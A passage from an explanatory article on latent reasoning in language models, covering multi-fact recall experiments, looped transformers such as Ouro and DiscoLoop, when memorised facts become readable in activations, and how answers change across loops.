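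Two questions illustrate the difference between parallel and sequential recall. The first is what you get by adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. A model can recall 92 and 76 in parallel and then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts. The second is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, number 82, but the model can't recall the element until it has computed the sum. Opus 4.5 got this wrong every time. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

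The pattern was the same on larger sets of similar questions. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 85.7% of the sums and 7.3% of the questions that required converting a sum into an element. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89.0% and 36.0%, respectively.

Recalling the facts seems to be harder than linking them. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-fact and three-fact question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-fact ones. But matching entries in a table is an easier task, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate recall.

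### Running the same layers again

Some researchers have changed the model so that it can take more steps in sequence without writing. A looped model passes its input through its layers, feeds the resulting activations back into the first layer and repeats this several times before it produces a token. Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the last layer's activations as the next input in place of a written token.

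*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of looped models called Ouro. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers. It runs these layers four times with the same weights, so each token passes through 96 layers of processing.

A small component called an exit gate can stop the process early. After each loop, it estimates the probability that the model should stop there, and the model stops once the combined probability passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the combined probability of having stopped by then is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, the model would therefore produce its token after the third loop.

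The researchers tested Ouro on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The 1.4B model got 41% right after one loop, 60% after two, 67% after three and slightly more after four. The gain from the first loop to the fourth exaggerates the benefit of looping, because a model built to use four loops answers poorly after one. Qwen3-1.7B, a model of similar size that doesn't loop, scored 62%.

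Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping lets a model store more information by training small models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter. But looped models learned to combine facts more easily, needing fewer training examples than ordinary ones for questions that linked three facts.

The researchers conclude that loops help a model use the knowledge it already has but don't add to that knowledge. They also point to differences between subjects in MMLU.

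| Subject | One loop (% right) | Four loops (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 31.0 | 79.1 |
| Formal logic | 23.8 | 57.9 |
| Abstract algebra | 27.0 | 36.0 |
| High school geography | 44.4 | 81.8 |
| World religions | 42.1 | 72.5 |
| Virology | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Global facts | 36.0 | 39.0 |

Scores rose a great deal in mathematics and logic, and very little in global facts and virology. But the gains don't divide between reasoning and knowledge as neatly as the paper suggests. Scores in geography and world religions, which depend heavily on remembered facts, also rose by 30 points or more, while abstract algebra rose by only nine. A better explanation may be that loops help with facts the model has stored but can't easily retrieve, but not with facts it never learned. A model this small has probably not learned many of the details needed to answer virology questions.

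### When a stored fact becomes available

If loops help a model retrieve stored facts, a fact should be easier to read from the model's activations after later loops. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, using small looped models that had memorised invented biographies. After each loop, they used a simple decoder to try to read a person's birthplace, employer and other details from the activations.

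They measured the result in bits. A birthplace chosen at random from 200 cities carries log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6. A decoder that does no better than guessing reads 0 bits, and one that always gives the right city a probability of 1 reads all 7.6.

The details emerged gradually, and they emerged later when the biographies covered more people. In models with eight loops, the decoder reached 95% of its final score after nearly four loops with 20,000 people and after nearly seven with 100,000. The final score was almost the same in both cases.

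This delay depended on training. The models had learned only from the answer they gave after the last loop, so training hadn't rewarded finding it sooner. When the researchers trained models to answer after every loop, with a separate output stage for each, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight versions. A single well-memorised fact therefore doesn't need several loops. The experiment provides less evidence about rare facts that a large model has only partly learned, which are the ones that thinking helps most to recall.

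Questions that link several facts do need the loops. In models that answered such questions, the names along the chain became readable in the activations one after another. When Massoli and colleagues replaced the activations for one of these names with those for a different name, the following steps and the final answer changed to match. So a mistake in an unwritten intermediate result can carry forward, as it does in a written one. The unwritten mistake is harder to catch because readers of the output can't see it.

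### Why a written word may help

A name can be present in a looped model's activations and still be hard for the next loop to use. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-loop model on individual facts about two separate groups of 500 invented people and things. The training also included questions that combined two facts, but only for one of the groups. The model then had to answer combined questions about both groups.

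It got 71.1% of the new questions about the first group right, but only 8.3% of those about the second. In both groups, the linking name could be read almost perfectly from the activations after the first loop. A model represents each token it reads as a fixed list of numbers called an embedding, and the problem was that those activations only loosely resembled the embedding of the right name.

The researchers then mixed the activations at that point with the name's embedding in roughly equal parts. Accuracy on both groups rose to nearly 100% without further training.

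When a model writes a name in its reasoning, the next pass takes in that name's clean embedding, the form in which the model has read names throughout training. This may be part of why writing down an intermediate fact helps so much with questions that combine facts.

Fu and colleagues built a model, also called DiscoLoop, that feeds embeddings back between loops. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested it on a version of the same task written as short sentences. An ordinary model, a plain looped model and DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2% of the questions about the second group correctly. DiscoLoop seems to have failed because it could copy its first guess at the answer from one loop to the next, so training put less pressure on it to learn the second step properly.

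Zhang and Chen designed models that pass the linking name along as an embedding but block this shortcut. Two of their three versions answered almost every question correctly when training rewarded only the final answer. When the models were trained to predict every token, as real language models are, the best version reached 78% on average and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts separately. It isn't clear yet whether the approach would work in a full-sized model.

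### Answers that change between loops

The experiments with filler and with combined facts measure how often a model's first answer is right. None of them tests whether a model can catch a wrong answer, or counts how many right answers become wrong with the extra computation. Looped models allow something closer to such a test, because a researcher can read a provisional answer after each loop and see whether it changes.

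Zhu and colleagues did this with 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, where the model had to say whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. Ouro's answer after the second loop matched its answer after the fourth in only 36% of cases. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons in writing, a simple classifier could predict the final answer almost perfectly from the model's activations before the reasoning began. The researchers argue that Ouro reconsiders its answer as it loops, while Qwen's written reasoning mostly justifies a decision already made.

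The paper doesn't report how many of the changed answers were improvements, but the MMLU scores allow a rough estimate. The 1.4B model's accuracy rose from 60.4% after two loops to 67.5% after four, so the later loops must have corrected at least 18% of the answers that were wrong after two. Running it for eight loops, twice as many as in training, lowered accuracy to 64.5%, so the extra loops must have spoiled at least 4% of the answers that were right after four. The true rates of correction and spoiling could both be much higher. MMLU also tests a mix of factual recall and reasoning.

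Too many loops can do more serious damage. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) modified Qwen3-1.7B so that three of its middle layers could repeat, and tested it on mathematics questions. It got 50.0% right with one pass through those layers, 54.7% with two, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. At least 13% of the questions it got right with two passes must therefore have been wrong with sixteen.

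They then trained a component to decide when to stop, based on whether further loops had improved the model's predictions in training. Accuracy rose to 56.9%, with an average of two loops per question. Using the correct answers to pick the best number of loops for each question would have raised accuracy to 61.0%. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap when they used correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. In both cases, the model sometimes reached the right answer and then moved away from it, and there was no reliable signal for when to stop.
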